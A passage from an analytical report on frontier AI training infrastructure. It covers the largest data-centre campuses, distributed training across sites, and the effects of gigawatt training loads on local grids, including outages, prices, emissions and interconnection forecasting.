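| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | none as of June | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
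| Meta Hyperion | none as of June | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Together the five sites would have 9.1 GW, but at most about a third of that was operating in late 2026. Plans also change. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when two new sites would return the record to its trend: QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, with 3.5 million H100 equivalents, and Hyperion, with 3.7 million. In October it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids to 2.25 million, about half of what the trend implies for November 2027.

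The largest data centre also doesn't necessarily host the largest training run. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are within roughly 10 km of each other, even if no network joins them. Colossus 2 has three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. GPT-6 Astra's training run, at an estimated 170 to 280 MW, would have needed only 10 to 16% of Colossus 2's current power, including cooling.

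Prometheus is better evidence that companies use these sites for large runs. According to Lee and colleagues, its hundreds of thousands of GPUs work as a single machine across several buildings, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million GPUs.

### How quickly companies build them

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, which counts from the first visible land clearing or construction. If it has no direct evidence of when a building started operating, it assumes the building started 150 days after workers finished the roof, or later if the cooling or power equipment wasn't ready. Detailed satellite images are infrequent, so the dates are approximate.

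Colossus 2 was faster than that. Land clearing began in February 2025, and the site had 239 MW of IT power by October and 946 MW by June 2026. Its total power, including cooling, passed one gigawatt less than 16 months after work began. But xAI had a head start because it expanded from an existing building. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory*, the company built Colossus 1 in four months after hearing it would take 24. It then doubled the number of GPUs in 92 days.

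Meta's Prometheus grew from 92,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025 to 760,000 in May 2026, but it also used an existing site, a conventional data centre in New Albany.

These times leave out much of the planning. Microsoft bought the land for Fairwater Wisconsin in mid-2023, according to *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026). The site had about 450,000 H100 equivalents by April 2026 and should be complete in 2028, about five years after the purchase.

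### Runs that have already spread out

Google trained Gemini Ultra, which it announced in 2023, in more than one data centre. It used data parallelism between large groups of chips and kept the more demanding forms of communication within each group. Google later split the training of Gemini 2.5 between several buildings.

Gemini is a limited precedent for spreading a gigawatt run across sites, however. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, training Gemini 2.5 probably involved two to four buildings close to one another and needed only 20 to 200 MW, with a central estimate of 40 MW. Nvidia tested a longer distance in May 2025 by training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

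Microsoft is attempting something much larger with a dedicated fibre network between its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* The network has 120,000 miles of fibre, some new and some bought years ago for other uses. Microsoft says it has to spread the work over several places because of the availability of land and power. Russinovich said in November 2025 that Microsoft's scale had made training across regions necessary, and that others hadn't run into the problem because they hadn't reached that scale.

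Epoch AI thinks the Atlanta site probably trains models for OpenAI. That doesn't mean OpenAI has trained a model across both sites, and Microsoft didn't name one in its announcement. As of June 2026, Epoch AI still described multi-campus training clusters as uncommon and demonstrated only below the frontier.

### A 10 GW run at 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out how a company could spread a 10 GW training run across the eastern United States. It picked 23 gas power plants from Illinois to Pennsylvania and Georgia, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The company would build a data centre near each plant and connect the data centres with a 4,800 km ring of fibre.

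Together, the sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs. At 30% utilisation, they could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 50 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's run. Epoch AI imagined that they would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, and estimated the time lost to communication as follows:

- With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, training would take about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each step could take 4.8 seconds.
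- At 16 bits per parameter, each gradient would be about 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits).
- Links of six petabits a second would carry that in 0.19 seconds.
- The signal would take another 0.024 seconds to travel the 4,800 km.

The exchange would therefore take about 0.22 seconds, or 4.5% of the time needed to process a batch. Even if every chip sat idle during the exchange, a 100-day run would take only about 4.5 days longer. The delay could be smaller, because chips can start sending part of the gradient while they are still calculating the rest.

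The next table applies the same method to other links, assuming that the chips wait for every exchange to finish.

| Bandwidth of each link | Time per exchange | Length of a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 32 hours | over 6,000 years |
| 200 terabits a second | 5.8 seconds | 220 days |
| 1 petabit a second | 1.2 seconds | 125 days |
| 6 petabits a second | 0.22 seconds | under 105 days |
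| Unlimited | 0.024 seconds | 100.5 days |

The second row is the capacity of MAREA, a large undersea cable across the Atlantic. Each link in the design needs 30 times that capacity. Distance alone would lengthen the run by only half a day.

Bandwidth on this scale is affordable because most of the cost of fibre comes from burying it. Epoch AI estimates that the whole network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for switches. Doubling the bandwidth would add roughly $150 million, since the company could put more fibre in the same trench. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates about $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the servers.

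The power supply is a weaker part of the design. The 23 plants' spare capacity adds up to almost exactly 10 GW, which leaves no margin. Epoch AI calculated that capacity from each plant's annual generation, but plants like these run mainly when the grid needs them most, so less of it is spare at those times. Epoch AI doesn't expect these particular plants to be able to supply that much power, and uses them to indicate how much might be available nearby.

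The batch size is uncertain too. DeepSeek trained V3 with batches of at most 63 million tokens, and Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion from published research. If the largest useful batch were a quarter of that, each step would take 1.2 seconds and the exchange would add 18%. The company could reduce the loss by buying more bandwidth.

Epoch AI also assumed that engineers had solved how to coordinate chips within each site. At Meta's improved rate, a run on 3.7 million GPUs would be interrupted about every 53 seconds. It would need to keep going when some of its equipment failed, even if all the chips were on one campus.

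Latency could eventually limit the size of training runs, however much companies spend on bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that the speed of communication between chips is limited unless their connections improve or the training method changes. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates the latency limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, at least 60 times the size of the 10 GW run, and projects that power will become a limit first.

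### Exchanging results less often

Developers could also use slower links. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before combining its changes with those from the other sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that researchers combined results only once every 500 steps with a small loss in performance. That cuts the bandwidth needed by a factor of 500. Sites can also send the gradient at lower precision, or only its largest numbers.

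The loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, spreading a 10 GW run across 23 sites would be like cutting its compute by a factor of about 1.8, and the model would be no better than one from a 5.5 GW run on a single campus. Laying enough fibre to avoid the loss would cost less than 1% as much as the data centres, so a company would probably choose to lay the fibre.

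DiLoCo matters more to groups that pool computers over the internet. Their largest pretraining runs have taken about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest models, and Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up this decade.

### A forecast that power would slow scaling

In April 2024, the forum post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* (Riché, 2024) gave a 33% probability that a shortage of power at single sites would soon slow the growth of training runs.

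GPT-4 needed perhaps 15 to 25 MW. Riché assumed that GPT-5 would use ten times as many GPUs as GPT-4 and need about 250 MW, more than the largest data centre known at the time. Another tenfold increase would bring GPT-6 to 2.5 GW. If a site that big took four years to build, the number of GPUs in the largest run could grow by only about 1.8x a year. Riché also assumed that developers couldn't train efficiently across several sites.

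In the replies to *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, Vladimir Nesov challenged that assumption. Google had already trained Gemini in several data centres, and Nesov thought a project costing over a billion dollars could probably get distributed training working on schedule. Few developers used it, but he thought this proved little because none had yet needed to. He thought the main question was whether AI systems would keep getting more useful at a reasonable cost. Riché largely accepted the argument and lowered the probability to 15%.

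Nobody had to settle the argument about distributed training, because companies built gigawatt sites faster than Riché had expected. Colossus 2 passed one gigawatt about two years after the post. Even so, training runs grew slowly. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra's run probably needed only about as much power as Riché had predicted for GPT-5. Larger sites were available by then, so a shortage of power at single sites doesn't explain the run's size. This supports Nesov's view that demand mattered more, although developers also had technical reasons to use their computing power for experiments.

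### Why single sites probably come first

Epoch AI concludes that companies will build multi-gigawatt sites before they rely on distributed training. A single campus has fewer links that can fail and needs simpler software. A company that builds in several states has to deal with different permits and regulations, and needs further permission for the fibre between its sites. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because it can run methods that need constant communication as well as those that don't.

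Power is the main reason to spread a training run across sites. The design's largest site would need about 800 MW, less than Colossus 2 uses at full load, and more places can supply that much. A company can also add sites later if its first campus can't expand. Epoch AI expects spreading out to become attractive for runs above 10 GW, with sites ranging from a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

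The need could arise sooner. At EPRI's middle growth rates, the largest run would need 1.7 GW in early 2028. Around the middle of that year, it would outgrow the completed Fairwater Wisconsin campus (about 2.7 GW including cooling). If power instead grows 1.8x a year, closer to the recent pace of training runs, the largest run would still fit there in 2030.

Companies might also build larger campuses than they have announced. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* argues that either Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, could expand to 7.4 GW with government backing. This would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's.

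Equipment makers are preparing for training runs that span several sites. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks for clusters spread over different regions.

### Reinforcement learning needs fewer fast links

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining. The model first makes many attempts at a task, and a program scores them. The developer then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely. Only this adjustment requires chips to exchange gradients frequently. Making the attempts is inference, which separate groups of chips can do without waiting for one another.

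The chips that make the attempts need an updated copy of the model from time to time, but the copy can be slightly out of date, and in asynchronous reinforcement learning it is often two to five steps behind. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and the developer updates it every five minutes. Sending each new version over a one-terabit-per-second link takes 16 seconds, and the other sites can keep working with the old version during that time. The attempts they send back are mostly text and take up much less space than the model.

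Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, used this method to train INTELLECT-2. More than 800 machines in different places contributed attempts, and together they used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. If a 1,000 MW run had the same ratio, only 200 MW would have to be in one place.

That ratio may not apply to the largest models. INTELLECT-2 had only 32 billion parameters, and Prime Intellect discarded attempts that taught the model nothing, which increased the share of inference. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 at a single site. But Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a real 10 GW run to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data, so its pretraining example is close to a worst case for communication.

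Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's AI training clusters before joining the data company VAST, argues that developers no longer need giant clusters. OpenAI's first reasoning model impressed people more than the much larger GPT-4.5, and Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older machine. In Lockwood's view, companies are still completing giant sites mainly because they planned them years ago, when larger models seemed the best way to make progress.

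Lockwood also examined a couple of dozen recent training runs and found that developers were training medium-sized models for hours or days instead of weeks. Short runs are easier to staff, and developers find out sooner if something has gone wrong. But Lockwood doesn't say whose runs they were, so they may not be typical of the leading labs' runs. Since the article appeared in May 2026, OpenAI has released the model with the largest known training run, and Meta has announced it is expanding Prometheus for its next frontier models.

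## What a gigawatt training site does to a local grid

Companies have already built several campuses of around a gigawatt, whether or not a single training run ever uses the full capacity of one. Such sites still account for a small share of national electricity use. CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity* (2026) reports a Harvard finding that hyperscale data centres, the very large sites of companies such as Amazon and Google, used almost 2% of US electricity between 2024 and 2025. But each site draws its power from one part of the grid, where it can be by far the largest customer.

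### How utilities plan for peak demand

A utility has to meet the highest demand of the year, which usually comes on a very hot afternoon or a very cold morning. It also needs a reserve in case a power plant fails or the weather is worse than expected. In the United States, a reserve of around 15% is common.

Suppose a utility has a peak demand of 3,000 MW and can call on 3,450 MW of supply, a 15% reserve. A new 150 MW load would cut the reserve from 450 MW to 300 MW, just under 10% of the new peak, which is uncomfortable but manageable. A new 1,000 MW load would leave the utility 550 MW short at the peak, and it would need another 1,150 MW of supply to restore the 15% reserve.

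The power also has to reach the site. Transmission lines carry it at high voltage from the power plants, and transformers at substations lower the voltage. Both overheat if they carry too much, and engineers have to allow for a line or transformer failing. If two 600 MW lines serve a site, the site can rely on only 600 MW, because either line might have to carry the whole load.

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) explains how grid operators usually decide whether they can connect a new customer. They take the limits of the lines and substations, subtract the capacity already promised, and compare the remainder with the most the new customer could draw during the annual peak. A region can therefore have plenty of spare generating capacity and still be unable to supply a particular site.

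### Site power as a share of the utility's peak

A simple measure of local grid stress is a site's power demand divided by the utility's peak demand. xAI's Colossus site needed about 150 MW when it trained Grok 3. That was 5% of the Memphis utility's peak, which implies a peak of about 3,000 MW. US peak demand is roughly 760 GW, according to figures in Song and colleagues' review. Colossus used 0.02% of that, so its share of the local peak was about 250 times its share of the national peak.

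| Site | Site power | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, early 2025 | 150 MW | Memphis utility's peak, 3,000 MW | 5% |
| Colossus 1 after doubling | 300 MW | Memphis utility's peak, 3,000 MW | 10% |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | about 1,740 MW | Memphis utility's peak, 3,000 MW | 58% |
| Meta's Louisiana campus, planned | 2,200 MW | New Orleans's peak, about 1,100 MW | 200% |

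The Colossus 2 figure includes cooling and assumes that the Memphis utility supplies the whole site. Any power generated on site would lower the ratio. The New Orleans comparison comes from Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025). Meta's campus is in another part of the state, and its utility serves a much larger area than the city, so the last row shows roughly how large the site is but not how much it strains its grid.

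The ratio leaves out some local details. Memphis's utility buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power supplier that covers most of Tennessee and parts of six other states. A shortage of power plants would therefore affect that whole region, while a shortage of substations would affect Memphis. A town that has lost a steelworks or a coal plant may have spare power lines that make it easy to connect a large site. These details matter a great deal when the ratio is 5%, but at 30% or more, almost any utility would need new supply.

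### Slower growth mostly changes the date

At EPRI's middle growth rate of 2.57x a year, training runs would take about 2.4 years to grow tenfold, from 100 MW to 1 GW. That time is the logarithm of the total increase divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor, or log 10 ÷ log 2.57.

The table starts from 100 MW in early 2025. A 300 MW run would draw 10% of Memphis's peak power demand, and a 1 GW run would draw a third.

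| Annual growth in power | Years to 300 MW | Years to 1 GW | Date of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.57x | 1.2 | 2.4 | mid-2027 |
| 2x | 1.6 | 3.3 | spring 2028 |
| 1.8x | 1.9 | 3.9 | around the end of 2028 |
| 1.5x | 2.7 | 5.7 | autumn 2030 |
| 1.23x | 5.3 | 11.1 | 2036 |

The largest training run in 2030 would draw about 11 GW if power use grows 2.57x a year, and about 760 MW if it grows 1.5x a year. For a utility with a 3,000 MW peak, even the smaller run would equal a quarter of that peak. The utility would need new lines, substations and power plants in either case, and slower growth would mainly give it three more years to build them. That might still not be enough, since Song and colleagues say grid projects usually take 5 to 10 years.

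This reasoning fails at very low growth rates. If training compute only doubles each year, EPRI's other assumptions imply that the power needed for a run grows 1.23x a year, and a gigawatt run wouldn't arrive until 2036. A utility could prepare for that within its normal planning. If developers stopped making runs larger, a gigawatt run would never arrive.

Some utilities already face the problem of supplying a gigawatt site, because New Carlisle and Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt in 2026, before a training run required that much power. For these utilities, the growth rate of training compute affects how much more power the sites will need.

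The forecast is also of little use for predicting the load on a local grid if companies spread their training runs across several sites. Five 200 MW campuses, each served by a different utility with a 3,000 MW peak, would each draw 7% of their utility's peak, compared with 33% for a single 1,000 MW campus. EPRI notes that companies have linked data centres 15 to 50 miles apart, and that the distance determines whether they avoid the limits of a single grid connection, a utility or a whole region. Two campuses 15 miles apart might use separate substations but still depend on the same utility.

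On-site generation also makes a site's grid demand differ from its total power use. A 1,000 MW campus with 800 MW of on-site generation normally draws only 200 MW from the grid, but it may need much more when its generators fail.

### Waiting for a connection

A data centre typically takes 18 to 36 months to build, much less time than the grid equipment it needs. Song and colleagues list the usual wait from planning a data centre to connecting it for ten cities and regions, including 10 years in Amsterdam and Tokyo, 7 in Virginia, 5 in Atlanta and 2.5 in Dallas. Delivery times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

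Developers first join an interconnection queue, the list of projects that have applied to connect to a grid. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the wait exceeds five years in some US regions. Speculative applications lengthen the queues. At the time of Song and colleagues' comparison, the grid operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and Alberta, Canada, had stopped accepting new applications.

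The consultant Rob Gramlich says that after about 25 years of little growth in demand, US utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" (Arshad 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*). Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60% of data centre projects to miss their developers' timelines of one to two years. Local opposition can add to the delay. On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

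Arshad also cites an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, which found that power to US data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown by 2%. But data centres took only about 5% of capacity in 2025, so 19% growth is about 1% of total capacity a year, or half of what the grid adds. The shortage is much worse in the few places where the new sites are going.

### Why training makes the load swing

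A site can also cause problems for the grid even when there is enough power for it. The IEA reports that the power draw of servers in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than 50% of their rated load within a second. For a site with 1,000 MW of servers, that is a swing of more than 500 MW, over three times the original capacity of Colossus.

The power draw of a training cluster swings quickly because its chips wait for one another at every step. They draw close to full power while they calculate, and many draw less while they exchange results, so the load of the whole cluster rises and falls together. Newkirk and colleagues note that one server's draw can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds, and that these changes coincide across all the servers in the job. Over an hour or a day, the load looks almost flat.

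Suppose a cluster has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, and each server's power draw varies by 4 kW. If the servers all change at once, the cluster's load moves by 50 MW. If they change independently, most of the changes cancel out and the load typically moves by about 0.45 MW, because random variation grows only with the square root of the number of servers. Serving customers can also cause rapid swings, but separate requests don't normally start and stop at the same moment.

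Supply and demand on a grid have to match continuously. When they don't, the frequency of the alternating current drifts from its normal 60 cycles a second (50 in Europe), and large deviations can damage equipment or cause blackouts. Power plants can't change their output by hundreds of megawatts in a second, so some grid operators limit how fast a large customer can change its draw. Alberta allows 10 MW a minute and Denmark 60 MW a minute, so a 500 MW change would take at least 50 minutes in Alberta and just over 8 in Denmark.

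Batteries at the site can even out swings in the servers' power demand. If the servers alternate every second between 1,000 MW and 500 MW, a battery can supply 250 MW during the high second and take in 250 MW during the low one. The grid then supplies a steady 750 MW. The battery has to react almost instantly, but it needs to store only about 0.07 megawatt-hours (MWh).

A sudden stop requires more storage. If a fault halts the run and the load falls by 500 MW, the battery has to absorb the excess while the site reduces its draw from the grid at the permitted rate. That takes about 35 MWh of storage under Denmark's limit and 208 MWh under Alberta's. The standard battery unit in Newkirk and colleagues' model holds 240 MWh but is rated at only 60 MW. One unit could store enough energy in either case, but the site would need nine to absorb 500 MW at once.

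The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. With the right incentives, those batteries could also help the grid, for example by supplying power when demand is high.

Disturbances can also travel from the grid to the site. When lightning strikes a power line, the voltage dips briefly, and a data centre's protective equipment may disconnect it from the grid and switch to backup power. The grid then loses a very large customer just as it is recovering from the fault. Operators in Texas, Alberta, Denmark, the Netherlands and France require large sites to stay connected through brief dips. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states, including Virginia, had no such rule at the time of Song and colleagues' review.

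### An index of regional stress

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects where Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple would put their data centres by 2030. Its Power Stress Index is the centres' projected annual electricity use in each region divided by the region's projected annual generation.

The six companies would use almost half as much electricity as Ireland generates. The ratio of their demand to local generation was above 0.25 in Oregon, between 0.20 and 0.30 in Virginia, Nebraska and Washington, and below 0.10 in Texas, Japan and Australia. Fewer than ten regions accounted for nearly two-thirds of all projected demand.

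The ranking is plausible, but the exact values are not reliable. Chen and colleagues had a language model read company reports and news articles, predict where each company would expand, and estimate how many chips each site would have and how much power they would draw. They gave more weight to places that companies described in positive terms. They projected supply by extending each region's 2019–2024 growth trend. They also call a value of 0.25 high stress in one part of the paper and moderate stress in another.

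The study's growth rates may be too low. In its fastest scenario, electricity use at new AI sites grows by 35% a year, but consumption at AI-focused data centres worldwide rose by 50% in 2025. The study also leaves out OpenAI and xAI as operators.

A statewide index also may not show a problem at one utility. Texas, for example, can have a low index and still contain a substation that a new campus would overload. In the study's middle scenario, each of the five largest hubs uses more than 15 TWh a year, an average of about 1.7 GW. A single campus the size of Colossus 2 could use that much if it ran at full load all year.

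### Outages near AI data centres

*Certificates without Electrons?* (Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian, 2026) uses the release dates of AI models to look for effects that have already happened. Its premise is that a developer's data centres run harder in the months around a release. If so, power quality near them should worsen compared with other places over the same months.

Golden and colleagues tested this in 71 utility areas with data from Whisker Labs, a company whose household sensors record outages, surges and drops in voltage. After releases, the power quality index worsened by 0.38 points in areas with AI data centres, compared with the rest. That is about nine-tenths of the normal variation between readings. They equate it to an increase from about one outage a year for the average customer to between one and a half and two.

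Golden and colleagues also examined the hourly output of fossil-fuel power plants between 2021 and 2023. Each generating unit within 20 miles of an AI data centre produced an extra 6.3 MW two months before a model release and 5.2 MW two months after it, increases of 2 to 3% on the average unit's output of 218 MW. They attribute the earlier increase to training and the later one to serving.

The study found no effect when it assigned release dates or locations at random, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Two other weaknesses are larger. Developers seldom disclose where they train a model, so the study often had to assume that a company's AI data centres in general were busier. An increase before a release could also mean that those areas were already growing faster than the others for reasons unrelated to the model.

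The effect is also surprisingly large, given that the releases date from 2023 and earlier, when training runs were small. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW, which would be less than 1% of a 3,000 MW peak. Short, sharp swings might do disproportionate damage, but the result needs to be confirmed with measurements at known sites. If it holds, a gigawatt site without batteries would be a serious concern for its neighbours.

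### What happens to electricity prices

New demand can push prices up or down. Suppose a utility spends $300 million a year on its grid and sells 10 TWh, so the grid costs customers 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then buys another 5 TWh. If the existing grid can carry it, the same $300 million is spread over 15 TWh and the cost falls to 2 cents. If the utility has to spend another $240 million a year on lines and substations, the cost rises to 3.6 cents. The IEA also distinguishes between systems with spare supply and those without.

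The dispute is sharpest in the territory of PJM, which holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in future years. The price jumped from about $30 to $270 per megawatt per day between 2023 and 2024, according to research that Golden and colleagues cite. Common Dreams reports a watchdog's finding that PJM's 65 million consumers will pay $16.6 billion, or about $255 each, to secure supplies for data centres up to 2027. Because the auction covers a large area, a data centre in Virginia can affect bills in Ohio or New Jersey. It is harder to determine how much of the jump data centres caused, since plant closures and auction rules also affect the price.

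Golden and colleagues estimated that AI activity raised wholesale prices by 25% in the area of ComEd, the utility for northern Illinois, but by only 1.9% in the area of AEP, which includes much of Ohio. They calculated these increases, rather than observing them, from estimates of how much AI adds to demand and how strongly supply responds to price. By the study's formula, a 25% price rise in ComEd's area would require demand to grow by about 800%, which is impossible. Unless the published figures are in different units, the 25% deserves very little weight.

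According to Arshad, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centres raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in California's southern Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas–Fort Worth. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that their study covers four US grids and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres. Wholesale power makes up 30 to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% increase would add 6 to 10% to the bill if the utility passed all of it on.

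Studies of household prices mostly find less:

- Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, describes a working paper by Rana, Kaps and Netessine on 385 data centres and 42 utilities. It estimates that data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per MWh, about 4% of the total increase, and industrial prices by $5.40 per MWh, about 15%.
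- A working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology puts the rise in household rates at 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).
- Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) found no statistically significant effect at the level of the utility. Its estimates ranged from an extra 35 cents a month to a saving of $2.

For a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, Rana and colleagues' estimate comes to $1.70 a month and the MIT figure to just under $4.

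*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), a study by EPRI researchers, notes that states with more new data centres have tended to have smaller electricity price increases. This doesn't show that data centres held prices down, because cheap electricity may have attracted them. The study therefore tries to isolate their effect by comparing changes in what households pay for the same amount of electricity.

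Averages over past years are also a poor guide for a utility that is about to connect its first gigawatt site. Rana and colleagues found smaller effects on households where the utility already had experience with large industrial customers. Newkirk and colleagues cite a Virginia legislative report estimating that growth in data centre infrastructure could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill. This is a projection for the state with the most data centres, so it doesn't contradict a national average of a dollar or two so far.

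### Gas turbines in Memphis

A company whose chips arrive before its grid connection may generate its own power, as xAI did in Memphis. After xAI doubled the size of Colossus, EPRI reported in August 2025 that the site was expected to draw 300 MW from the grid by that autumn and was using gas generators to cover the shortfall until then. EPRI also cites a June 2025 TechCrunch article about a lawsuit over xAI's use of more than 400 MW of gas turbines without permits.

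Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form ozone. Suppose turbines without special controls emit 0.4 kilograms per MWh. Running 400 MW of them all year would release about 1,400 tonnes. An exhaust catalyst that removed 90% would cut that to 140 tonnes, so a permit that requires one would make a large difference to the people nearby.

How much of the turbines' pollution reached Memphis homes depends on how many turbines ran, for how long and with what controls, as well as on the wind and the height of the exhaust stacks. The lawsuit alone doesn't establish the amount. Air measurements would have to separate the turbines' share from the pollution produced by traffic and other industry.

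Golden and colleagues found extra output at fossil-fuel plants, which suggests that grid power can cause pollution too. But a large power plant usually has tall stacks and permanent pollution controls, while temporary turbines at a data centre can be much closer to homes. Nearby residents are exposed to the pollution even if the computing serves customers elsewhere.

### On-site generation and its costs

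Many developers now plan to generate their own power for longer periods. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas generation to serve data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Some grid operators encourage or require this. Since December 2025, Ireland's grid operator has required new data centres above roughly 10 MW to provide generation on or near the site. PJM has proposed connecting customers faster if they add their own supply.

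A site without grid backup needs spare generators to cover breakdowns, maintenance and sudden changes in load. The IEA estimates that developers must build 30 to 70% more gas capacity than the site's demand, so a 1 GW campus would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. Colossus roughly fits this estimate, with over 400 MW of turbines at a 300 MW site, though some of the turbines may never have run at the same time.

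Gas power isn't necessarily quick to build either. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and Newkirk and colleagues report waits of four to seven years for new ones. Satellite images reviewed by the IEA indicate that only about a fifth of US on-site gas projects have started clearing land or building.

Newkirk and colleagues compared a grid connection and on-site gas with solar panels and batteries. They counted both the cost of electricity and the value of the computing a company loses while it waits for power. On that basis, a solar and battery system that supplies direct current was the cheapest option in 85% of US locations, or 55% if developers could get gas turbines sooner. It was rarely the cheapest when they counted only the cost of electricity. Solar panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so this design avoids some conversion losses.

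Delay affects the result most because a chip rents for many times what its electricity costs. At $2 an hour, 100,000 GPUs would earn about $1.75 billion in a year. A company could pay several times the normal price for power and still gain financially if that got its site running a year earlier. If the company expects the delay, however, it could postpone buying the chips, so the lost rent overstates the delay's cost.

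Solar power also needs a lot of land. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a site that constantly draws 1 GW needs at least 4 GW of them. At two hectares per megawatt, that is 8,000 hectares, which rules out most sites near cities.

On-site generation seems to protect neighbours from poor power quality. In Golden and colleagues' data, the power quality index worsened by 0.23 points where data centres did not generate their own power and improved by 0.12 points where they did. But only 87 of roughly 12,500 facilities had on-site generation, and companies may have built those where the grid was already better.

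Two Harvard energy-law researchers, Ari Peskoe and Eliza Martin, suggest that technology companies could build private energy parks with no connection to a utility's customers, Harvard Magazine reports. Households would then pay nothing for a site's lines and power plants, but the site wouldn't help them pay for the existing grid. The park's generators would also sit unused whenever the data centre didn't need them.

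### Running flexibly at peak times

A grid is at full capacity for only a few hours a year. A data centre that agreed to cut its load during those hours might be able to connect without waiting for new equipment. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found the US power system could take on 76 GW of new load, about a tenth of its current peak, if the new customers could cut 0.25% of their use.

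Cutting a site's power use by 0.25% over a year is the same as shutting it down completely for 22 hours or running it at half load for 44. A 1 GW site with about 670,000 H100s would lose roughly $29 million in rent at $2 per GPU-hour. Waiting a year for a firm connection would cost it about $12 billion at the same rate.

A training run can pause if the developer saves the state of the model first, and losing 22 hours would make a 100-day run less than 1% longer. Slowing down only some of the chips works less well, since the others have to wait for them. A site that serves customers can send some requests to data centres elsewhere if those have spare chips. In either case the operator has to reduce the load gradually, or the response to a shortage would itself cause a sudden swing in demand.

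Grid operators in several places, including Texas, the Netherlands, Ireland, France and Britain, already offer connections on these terms. But the 76 GW is a national total, and much of the spare capacity may be far from where companies want to build. If the substation serving a site can carry only 300 MW, a 1 GW campus would have to cut its load by 70% all year, so the utility would still need to build a bigger substation.

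## Planning for load that may not arrive

A utility has to order a new substation years before a data centre needs it, and often before anyone knows whether the company will build the site. The equipment will arrive late if the utility waits to be sure, but if it orders early and the company pulls out, other customers may have to pay. Utilities decide how much to build based partly on the applications they receive, and these can greatly exaggerate demand.

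### From applications to a forecast

A developer that wants a grid connection requests a certain amount of power for a certain place and date, and joins the interconnection queue. The utility studies how the site would affect its lines and substations. It also uses the queue to predict demand, so an application for 100 MW in 2030 can become part of the load forecast for that year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*.

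A utility that doesn't want to count every application in full can multiply three numbers:

forecast load = power requested × chance that the site opens × share of that power it uses

Suppose a utility's queue holds 4,000 MW of requests. Developers have signed contracts for 1,000 MW, the utility has finished studying another 1,000 MW, and the remaining 2,000 MW are new applications. If the utility gives these groups a 90%, 40% and 10% chance of opening, it expects 1,500 MW to open. If those sites use 80% of what they ask for, the forecast load is 1,200 MW, less than a third of the queue.

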